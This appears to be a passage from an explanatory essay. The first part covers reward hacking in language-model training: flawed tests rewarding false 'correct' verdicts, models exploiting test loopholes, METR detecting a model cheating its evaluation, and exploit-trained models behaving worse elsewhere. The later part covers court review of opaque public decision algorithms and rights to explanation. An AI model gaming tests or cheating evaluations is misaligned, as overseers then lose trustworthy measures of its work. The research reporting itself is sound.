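*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a simple case in which developers ask a language model whether a short program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm it. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because tests can only reveal faults. Training that uses tests to check this answer therefore rewards "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, even if they missed one.

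For example, the model might produce eight answers about one such program. Four are "correct", and each earns 1 point. Four are "buggy", but only one of these includes an input that makes the program fail, so that one earns 1 point and the other three earn 0. The average is 0.625. GRPO, a widely used training method, makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. All four false "correct" answers score above average and three of the four honest attempts to find a bug score below it, so the model becomes more likely to answer "correct". It also makes fewer attempts to find bugs, so it has fewer chances to get better at finding them.

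The paper found that two rewards with the same expected value at the start can lead to opposite results. Under one, a checker has to confirm the failing input, so a model that gets better at finding bugs receives more reward by looking for them. The other gives the same average reward at first but no extra reward for improvement.

The town would face a similar problem if it rewarded a program for each euro recovered, because some people repay money they don't owe rather than appeal. Those euros would add to the reward like any others, so training would favour picking people who are unlikely to appeal.

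Automatic checks don't fully prevent this, although some researchers expected them to. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that such checks effectively eliminate reward hacking, since a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. That is fair as far as what a compiler checks, but a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of correct answers written in an equivalent form. Those errors penalise good answers rather than reward bad ones, but in both cases the model is trained on the checker's verdict.

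In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured how far a flawed reward can diverge from real success. They trained a coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. They also scored its programs on a complete set of tests that didn't affect the reward. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought training was going well. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports a similar result. Its models trained with a loophole came to earn more reward than a model trained without one, but lost their reasoning ability.

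The effects can spread beyond the original task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, with hints in the prompt about how to exploit them. They then put the model in unrelated situations, including one where it could benefit by framing a colleague for misconduct. Behaviour worsened across these situations only in models that had learned to exploit the tests.

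In another version, the training prompt told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. These models still exploited the tests, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to exploit them. So rewarding much the same behaviour led to different conduct in new situations, as the payslip and paper rules did. The finding may not hold for every model. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

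Cheating on tests also makes finished systems hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task rules out, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

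| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it believed the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

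### Mistakes or goals?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still see no need to talk about goals. D'Amour and colleagues explain the failures they report entirely in terms of data and models. The CoinRun agent might simply have learned a habit, such as moving right and jumping over obstacles, that worked on the levels it had seen. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) provides some support for this, as its analysis of a CoinRun agent suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent can't have preferred the end of the level to the coin.

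Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of their agent were inconsistent with each other. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made that wall permeable. If the actor had been choosing moves that led to the positions the critic valued most, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

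The sceptic therefore has a good case against goals in the representational sense, at least for CoinRun. But the permeable wall shows that a goal description in the behavioural sense can help predict what the agent will do. "Get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fit the agent's behaviour in training, but only "move right" predicts that it would carry on through the wall. "The agent makes mistakes when the coin moves" is true, but it doesn't predict what happens at the wall.

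Describing a system by its goal is most useful when the system stays competent in new conditions and reaches the same end by different routes. Langosco and colleagues turned a version of this idea into a formal test. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a list of possible goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed set of moves with no goal. On a small grid, one simulated agent walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another agent, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, got 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that a useful set of candidate goals is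 hard to define in advance.

Ordinary error is a weak explanation for reward hacking in capable models, because better models should make fewer errors. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) asked models to work out general rules from examples, and found that the models used shortcuts more often when they had more computing power for each answer. Both results are more likely if models are trying to pass the check than if they are confused.

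Beigi and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the reward partway through training. They copied a model that had already learned to exploit the tests, closed two of the three known loopholes and continued training. Whichever loophole remained then accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the exploits. When the researchers rewarded the model on the complete tests instead, its exploit rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent. After they restored the flawed reward, the rate rose back to 25 per cent within 22 training steps, whereas the original model had needed 164 to reach that rate.

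A model that had only memorised one trick should have stopped exploiting the tests when that trick no longer worked. But the researchers kept training the model throughout, so the new reward may have taught it to use the remaining loophole. The model's quick return to exploiting the tests is better evidence that it had retained something general about passing flawed tests.

Saying that the town's model "flags paper forms" describes a goal only in a very thin sense, since it just restates which input the model weights heavily. It is still more useful than an error count. An inspector who knows only that the model was wrong about 200 applications can expect more errors, but knowing about the paper forms lets the inspector predict whom the model will wrongly flag next. If a doctor deleted the asthma term from the pneumonia model, the model would not look for another way to send asthma patients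 home, so saying that it "aims" to do so adds nothing.

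## How opacity hinders the review of public decisions

Suppose the town's model flags a woman's application because she sent it on paper. She has a good complaint if she can find this out, but the letter she receives mentions incomplete income details instead. The caseworker who signed it may not know that the paper form made a difference, and a judge will see only the evidence the two sides present.

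In many countries, a person affected by a public decision can ask for *judicial review*, in which a court checks whether an authority made the decision lawfully, not whether it made the best one. Judges developed judicial review for human officials, so they mostly ask what an official was trying to achieve and what the official took into account. Those questions are hard to answer about a system when nobody in court knows its objective.

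### Where the opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or the state, a lack of technical knowledge among those who want to understand the system, and the scale and complexity of learned models. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies these distinctions to the work of judges in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024).

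A supplier may treat the town's list of inputs as a trade secret, or a council may withhold the list in case dishonest applicants adapt to it. A judge can deal with this secrecy by ordering disclosure, if necessary only to a "confidentiality ring", a small group of people who promise not to pass on what they see. Lack of technical knowledge can largely be solved by paying an expert. Complexity is harder to overcome, since even the engineers who built a large neural network may not know what it has learned. A claimant who wins an order for the code may be unable to read it, and the expert she hires may find a million weights with no obvious meaning.

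An authority that calls its system a black box may be right about the rule the model learned. But the model's complexity doesn't hide the label it was trained to predict, and doesn't excuse the authority from disclosing that label.

Some software shapes the official record of a decision. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes an example from the US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits. Examiners who make the first decision on a claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through a five-step test from the regulations, using a series of screens and required fields, and turns their answers into a standard explanation. This explanation becomes the agency's official account of the decision, and judges who review the case rely on it.

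If the program doesn't let examiners enter a line of reasoning that the regulations allow, the explanation won't contain it. A judge then can't tell whether the examiner considered the point and rejected it or never had the chance to consider it. Talbert cites a change in version 9.0 that stopped examiners from deciding a claim under one of the agency's vocational rules, although the regulation stayed the same. Talbert says the change prevented *inadvertent* use of the rule, so the agency may only have been blocking a common mistake. But someone reading the finished explanation couldn't tell whether the software had prevented a mistake or excluded an argument that the regulations allow.

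Talbert considers another example stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from the software it uses to assess detainees, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half. Officers there could no longer use the software to recommend a particular outcome, whereas eCAT structures how examiners reach a decision. Software can affect decisions in these ways without machine learning or trade secrets. A claimant could read the full record and still not know what the software had kept out of it.

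### What a court asks, and what it needs to know

English judges can overturn a decision on several grounds, and courts in many other countries ask similar questions. Each ground requires different evidence about a decision system, so a different kind of opacity can hinder review on each.

Parliament grants a power for a purpose, and an official who uses it for another purpose acts unlawfully. If a statute lets the town investigate applications to find wrong payments, the town may not use investigations to discourage people from applying. To show that a decision system serves an improper purpose, a claimant would need to know its label or reward and why someone chose it. She might look for a memo in which the supplier proposes to train the system on euros recovered. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the people who made these choices know what they chose.

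Even full disclosure may not help her, because this ground concerns what people intended. A system can optimise for something nobody intended, as the hospital software did when it ranked patients by cost. A claimant in a similar case against a public body would do better to rely on another ground.

*Relevant and irrelevant matters.* An official must consider the matters the law requires and ignore those it rules out. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who took newspaper campaigns into account when fixing the minimum sentence for two children convicted of murder. The courts held the decision unlawful. To apply this test to a decision system, a judge would need a list of its inputs and some account of how each affects the score. Sales suggests that judges look at whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose, how accurate the system is in live use, and how certain it is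 that the inputs cause the predicted outcome. They should also check whether the official considered matters outside the system.

A judge who knew that the town's model relied on whether a form was submitted on paper could easily call that factor irrelevant. If the data has a "submitted on paper" column, only secrecy can hide the model's use of it. If the model reads scanned images, there is no such column, and the model's complexity hides the rule even from the town. Opacity like eCAT's makes it hard to prove the opposite fault, that an official failed to consider something relevant.

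*Rationality.* A decision is irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it. To assess this, a court needs evidence of whether the score predicts what the authority says it is looking for, preferably from cases that staff chose at random. Even when the authority discloses all its figures, a judge may not see what is wrong with them. When the town sent all its checks to group B, it relied on records that past investigations had skewed. Its lawyer could still truthfully tell the court that the records showed twice as many errors in B, and a judge without statistical advice might well find the policy reasonable.

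English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often require them, and fairness sometimes does too. In one leading case, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a prison term must show "how his mind is working". The nearest equivalent for a model is an account of what produced the score and what the score predicts. If the model is complex, the authority may be unable to say what produced the score, and will then be tempted to write a rationale afterwards.

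Judges are already suspicious of reasons that officials give after a challenge begins, particularly new ones. Sales thinks they should be somewhat more willing to accept later explanations of automated decisions, because producing reasons on the spot could slow the system down. He adds that they should take special care when the official responsible can't personally explain the output. An explanation of a model written months later is always a reconstruction, since nobody remembers making the decision. Its advantage over an official's memory is that an expert can test it by running the model again, if the authority kept the same version.

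The duty of sufficient inquiry requires officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. Lawyers call it the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case that Huq (2026) retells in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It then had to select pupils in a hurry, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State directed the council to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord Diplock found that the minister had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

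Huq argues that when an official relies substantially on an AI recommendation, this duty should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The town's officials would have to ask what the label was, and whether anyone had tested the model on incomplete online forms and with what results. Sales similarly suggests that an authority should have to make reasonable checks for bias before it adopts a system.

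Failure to make sufficient inquiries is probably the most promising ground for challenging an opaque system, because the crucial evidence is about the authority. A claimant may be able to win by showing that officials never asked what the score meant, even if neither side can explain the model. Secrecy can help her, since officials have not found out what the score meant if the supplier refused to tell them. But as Huq explains, later courts have held that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A council that read the supplier's brochure and one favourable test report might meet that standard. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the standard is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a large part. Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more they need to know about it to decide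 rationally.

Whichever ground a claimant chooses, she has to gather evidence under rules better suited to human decisions. English judicial review rarely involves oral evidence, and courts don't normally order the authority to hand over documents. They rely on the authority's *duty of candour*, which requires it to explain the relevant facts even when they hurt its case. This duty doesn't help much if a supplier holds the facts. A claimant must also apply promptly, and within three months at most unless the court extends the time, but bias may only show up after the system has made many decisions.

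Sales would relax these rules, for example by extending time limits and admitting more expert evidence. If an authority cannot explain how its system works, he says, courts may have to presume the decision was unlawful and have a human official make it again. That would give authorities a strong reason to buy systems they can explain. However, these are proposals in a conference paper, and other judges don't have to adopt them.

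### Secret scores in Houston

Secrecy was central to a case that teachers brought against the Houston school district in Texas. The district used scores from EVAAS, software made by the company SAS, to evaluate teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, compared with the average growth across the state. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and didn't reveal them to the district, which couldn't check a score itself.

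In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith held that a jury could find the district's procedure unfair, and he let that claim go to trial. The US Constitution requires fair procedure before a public employer takes away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. The teachers' expert testified, without contradiction, that nobody could verify a score without the company's equations, code and assumptions. The district had also told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores.

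The judge rejected the argument that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational. American courts require only a loose connection between a policy and a legitimate aim, and he thought even an imprecise way of finding effective teachers could satisfy that test. The teachers therefore made progress on checking their scores but not on challenging what the district had chosen to measure.

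The case was settled in October 2017, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that the teachers couldn't verify. No trial court decided whether the procedure had been unfair, and Smith's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Smith also accepted that SAS could keep its methods secret. He thought the remedy for an unfair policy based on secret algorithms was to overturn the policy, which left the district free to choose a system that teachers could check.

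### An open rule in South Africa

A South African court could see much more easily what an automated system did. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It originally paid R350 a month and now pays R370, which Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, puts at about 23 US dollars. People had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compared their details with government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and had their banks check how much money had come into their accounts. SASSA refused anyone who had received more than R624 in a month.

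The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, and Judge Leonard Twala found largely in their favour in January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He objected that the bank check counted every deposit as income. An applicant with no earnings who borrowed R700 from a cousin would fail it, while one who earned R600 every month would pass. Some applicants also shared an account with relatives or held money for other people. The check used total deposits as a proxy for income, but Twala held that "income" in the regulations means regular money from work, business or investments.

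Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. Applicants said in sworn statements that SASSA had refused them because their names appeared on a database, without checking why. The state argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, a suggestion Twala called absurd. He ruled that the bank check, the database check, the online-only rule and the ban on submitting new evidence on appeal were unconstitutional. But he considered the application form's questions about gifts and other help legitimate, because SASSA could disregard answers that didn't amount to income or financial support.

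Twala didn't need the source code for any of this. The regulations named the checks, and once the agency's method was before the court, a lay reader could see how adding up deposits would exclude people who were entitled to the grant. SASSA's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument and inhuman. Gaffley lists opacity among the wider concerns about automated systems, and a refused applicant may well not have known which database had led to the refusal. But publishing all the code would not have stopped the agency counting the cousin's loan as income. The main fault was a bad rule that the state applied openly and defended in court.

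Because the rule was visible, Twala could compare the checks' stated purpose with what they did, and he inferred a different real objective. He held that the state used the database check with the "ulterior purpose" of excluding eligible people, and that it kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and so the cost. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

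The inference is open to challenge. The state knew that the checks excluded eligible people, but this doesn't prove that it intended to exclude them. The National Treasury told the court that the safeguards existed to prevent fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method could prove income as reliably. The approval figures are also inconclusive. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect, but those regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Part of the fall must therefore reflect the lower limit, so the total doesn't show the effect of the automated checks alone.

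Twala himself gave the state permission to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The state warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). In late November the court had still not given judgment. By then the wait was delaying a permanent income support policy (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

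### A tool that assessors could not override

In November 2025 the Australian government made its Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for aged care. A human assessor collects information about an older person, and the tool uses it to assign a funding classification. People complained that professionals who saw a result they thought was wrong had no power to change it. According to the technology news outlet iTnews, many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were given a lower classification than before.

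The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, confirmed in April 2026 that an inquiry into the tool was under way. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's results. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the tool had classified, or how many of them knew they could request a review. Senators from several parties then passed a bill requiring such tools to "support, not replace" the assessors' professional judgement. The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in mid-2026.

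The ban on overriding the tool was public, and it would have been just as objectionable if the department had published the scoring formula. An English legal doctrine against such rigidity forbids officials who have discretion from refusing to use it. The doctrine helps less where the rules themselves remove the discretion, which is why the senators needed to change the Act.

Opacity makes it hard to tell why a person's classification fell as her health declined. The tool might weigh some inputs perversely, the assessor might have recorded something differently, or the earlier classification might have been too generous. An assessor can override the result without finding out the cause, but the next person with the same condition would then depend on getting an equally confident assessor. The power to override also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In the hospital study, doctors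 had the final say but barely changed which patients the software selected.

Requiring assessors to record each override and the reason for it would help with both problems. If assessors kept raising the classification of people with dementia, for example, the department would have good evidence of what the tool was missing. Australian policy is mixed, however. iTnews also describes a government bill on disability insurance that would let computers make decisions involving discretion or evaluative judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said the bill would make such decisions harder to review.

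### Are human officials any easier to see into?

Human decisions are also opaque to the judge who reviews them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. Much of human thinking is inaccessible to the person doing it, and a sincere official may give reasons that had little to do with the decision. When we ask an official to explain a decision, we expect to hear about aims and beliefs, not neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for a machine.

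Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because people who discriminate may hide their motives or be unaware of them. But an algorithm's designers have to specify what it should predict and which data it should learn from. An investigator who has those records can read the objective and run the model on altered files. The town could submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the district, and compare the scores. This test would not work on a caseworker, who would notice the repetition.

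This argument shows that a court shouldn't reject automated decisions just because it can't follow every step. But the argument depends on access, as Kleinberg and colleagues recognise when they call for rules that would make developers keep and produce these records. In Houston, not even the school district could examine the algorithm. An algorithm that outsiders can't test has none of the advantages they describe, while an official's colleagues can at least notice what the official does.

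A single mistake can also spread further in a system than in one official's work. A prejudiced caseworker affects the files on her desk, while a bad rule in the town's model affects all 1,000 applications. A bad rule in the SRD grant affected a scheme with millions of applicants. Sales points out that English courts have no formal procedure for examining all the claims arising from one algorithm together. Judges are also reluctant to assess a whole policy statistically. Sales suggests using test cases, and requiring the authority to explain the system's wider results once there are signs of a systemic fault.

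Scale can also help, but only after somebody discovers the bad rule. A town can then correct the rule and run every old file again, whereas it would have to retrain forty prejudiced caseworkers one by one.

Repeated mistakes also make second opinions less useful. Suppose an official wrongly refuses an entitled applicant with probability $p$, and a second official, who makes the same error equally often, looks at the refusal. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

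$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, the first official wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 entitled applicants. If the two officials' errors are independent, so that $\rho = 0$, about 10 people remain refused after the second look. Colleagues share training and guidance, so a correlation of 0.2 might be more realistic, and 28 people would then remain refused. If the same model makes both decisions from the same data, $\rho$ is 1 and all 100 remain refused, even though the model in this example is no less accurate than the officials.

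The SRD grant's regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so a reviewer had only the original information. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic judgment* (Roberts, 2026) reports campaigners' claims that 99 per cent of appeals failed and that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time. A 99 per cent failure rate would normally suggest that the original decisions were sound, but it is weak evidence of that if the appeal couldn't take account of what the original check had missed. The state conceded before Judge Twala that the appeal process was too narrow.

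Another difference is that people can question an official. They can ask what would have changed the decision, present a new fact, or point out that the reasons don't make sense. An answer may be dishonest or mistaken, but it commits the official to a position that a later decision or an old email can contradict. Being able to question officials matters less in an English courtroom than one might expect, because judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses.

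It matters more before a case gets that far. An applicant who can speak to the person deciding her case can explain that the R700 was a loan. Sales notes that hearings are partly meant to inform the decision-maker and partly to treat people as "capable of explaining themselves", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Someone at the authority could serve both purposes for an automated system if they know what the system optimises and have the power to depart from it. The Australian assessors met the people they assessed and could hear their explanations, but had no power to change the classification.

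## What the law requires authorities to disclose

The woman whose paper form led to a check could write to the town and ask how the model scored her. Whether the town must answer, and in how much detail, depends on the country and often on how much of the decision a human official made.

### A customer who could not afford ten euros

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is a major ruling on explanations of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract at €10 a month because of weak credit standing, based on an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case concerned a private company, but the law at issue, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to public bodies.

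Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of its trade secrets. It had already given her a score and explained that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. The company still sent nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had already done enough.

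CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court. The court noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The judges saw clear indications that the company's information was wrong. If they were right, the company had explained a different result from the one used to deny CK her contract. The Court of Justice took no position on whether the mismatch was real.

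The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an age band, for example). To let CK check this information, the company should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought nobody could verify the company's account with less. It asked the Court of Justice what counts as "meaningful information", and whether that information must let the person determine that the decision really was based on it.

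The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The organisation responsible must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest decisions made solely by automated means, and that they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real result and, if the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" calculation, what the difference was.

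Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But an organisation can't use a calculation's complexity as a reason not to explain it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a *counterfactual explanation*, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result. The town, for instance, could tell an applicant that she would have scored 0.05 instead of 0.95 if she had applied online.

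Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that thinks the required information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. In Houston, by contrast, the judge let SAS keep its methods secret. CK might still see very little under this ruling.

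According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court must decide CK's dispute itself, but the Court's interpretation binds it and other national courts that face a similar issue.

### An explanation to follow and one to check

An applicant may understand an explanation but have no way to check it. For example, if a paper application without a payslip scores 0.95, the town might tell the applicant, "With a payslip, you would have scored 0.05," but she can't tell whether that's true.

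In the earlier payslip model, the fixed term was −3 and the weights on "no payslip" and "on paper" added up to 6. If she had sent the same paper form with a payslip, only the weight on paper, $w_p$, would have counted:

$$\hat{R}(\text{paper, with payslip}) = \sigma(-3 + w_p)$$

If $w_p$ is 0, this comes to 0.05 and the letter is correct. If $w_p$ is 6, it comes to 0.95 and the payslip would have made no difference. Her own score is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to work out which is true.

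She could find out from the formula if she could be sure that the town had given her the one it used. She could check this against other people's scores. If somebody else sent a paper form with a payslip and scored 0.95, the letter is wrong. The Vienna expert's list of scores would have let CK make this kind of comparison. But the scores are other people's personal data, and few applicants could make much use of a formula and a table of values.

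The Court of Justice of the European Union gave priority to an explanation that a person can follow. It did not forbid companies to supply a formula alongside a plain explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that CK can use another part of Article 15 to check that her personal data are correct. That check would reveal an error such as a wrong date of birth, but it would not reveal a false account of how the company used correct data.

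A regulator or court could do a better job of checking the account. A regulator can compare a formula with thousands of scores without publishing any of them, and under the GDPR it can demand all the information it needs for its work. But the judges described the hand-over of trade secrets as a way to decide how much the person may see, not as a way to test whether the explanation is true. The regulator would have to decide to run that test. CK's history is not encouraging, since she had a final court ruling in her favour and the city responsible for enforcing it accepted an explanation that the Vienna judges later doubted.

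Even the expert's full list would have left out the target variable. CK would have learned how the company calculated her score, but not whether it was meant to predict missed payments, court action over debts or something else. The Court read Article 15(1)(h) as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. The judges did not address whether this includes what the score predicts, but a claimant could reasonably argue that it does, since it's hard to contest a score without knowing what it predicts.

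### The right in the AI Act, and when it starts

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain clearly what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

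Article 86 could help people even when a human official signed the decision about them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. The Commission had not adopted the final version when the note appeared in November. But an authority might satisfy the wording of Article 86 without disclosing much about the system's objective. For example, it could write, "The system ranked your application for a check, and an inspector then found your income details incomplete." This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not disclose that the ranking imitates caseworkers' suspicions.

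It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains. A week earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on paper the right has applied since August 2026.

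An authority could still make two arguments for refusing a request. The first is that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the uses listed in Annex III, and that anyone can already check whether benefits are on that list.

The second argument is harder to answer because it rests on the Act's exemption for older systems. When a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design afterwards. The exemption covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so it seems to include Article 86. It ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A benefits office that launches a system in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore claim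 that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation for almost three years.

A court might prefer a more generous reading. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the standards weren't ready, and an official doesn't need a technical standard to write a letter explaining a decision. But until a court rules, people affected by existing systems would be unwise to count on Article 86. They can still use the GDPR if the decision about them was automated enough to qualify.

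### When an official signs the decision

The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. Parliament added Article 22C to it in 2025, and the article has been in force since 5 February 2026. It applies to significant decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and bases at least partly on personal data. As Huq explains, the people affected have a right to information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

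These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if an AI system materially influenced the outcome. Huq calls such cases "augmented decision-making", a term from the legal scholar Oliver Butler. Many public systems work this way, including Amsterdam's and the imaginary town's. A person refused by a computer alone may therefore have a right to more information than one refused by an official who followed the computer's advice.

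A lot depends on what counts as "meaningful". The doctors in the hospital study, for example, had the final say but changed little. A council could show how often its officials depart from the score, but a low rate is ambiguous. Officials who accept 98 of 100 recommendations may have studied each file and agreed with the model, or they may have stopped reading the files. The council could check by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the officials' work and counting how many they catch.

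The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the agency could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could argue that it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The Court had paused CK's case until the SCHUFA ruling, but the Vienna judges did not withdraw their questions afterwards, because the ruling didn't settle what an explanation must contain.

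Under the SCHUFA approach, the town's ranking might count as an automated decision if its inspectors rely on it heavily, despite the caseworker's signature. The argument would be weaker than for a credit refusal, because the ranking only leads to a check. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, which came after the UK left the EU.

A British applicant in an augmented case can still ask for a copy of her data. She may also be able to argue in court that officials failed in their *Tameside* duty to find out what they needed to know. Huq notes that the Court of Appeal reaffirmed in 2019 that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is that it has the relevant information. This argument could force officials to learn what a score means before they rely on it. But they could fulfil the duty without explaining the score in the letter they send her.

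### Finding out that a system exists

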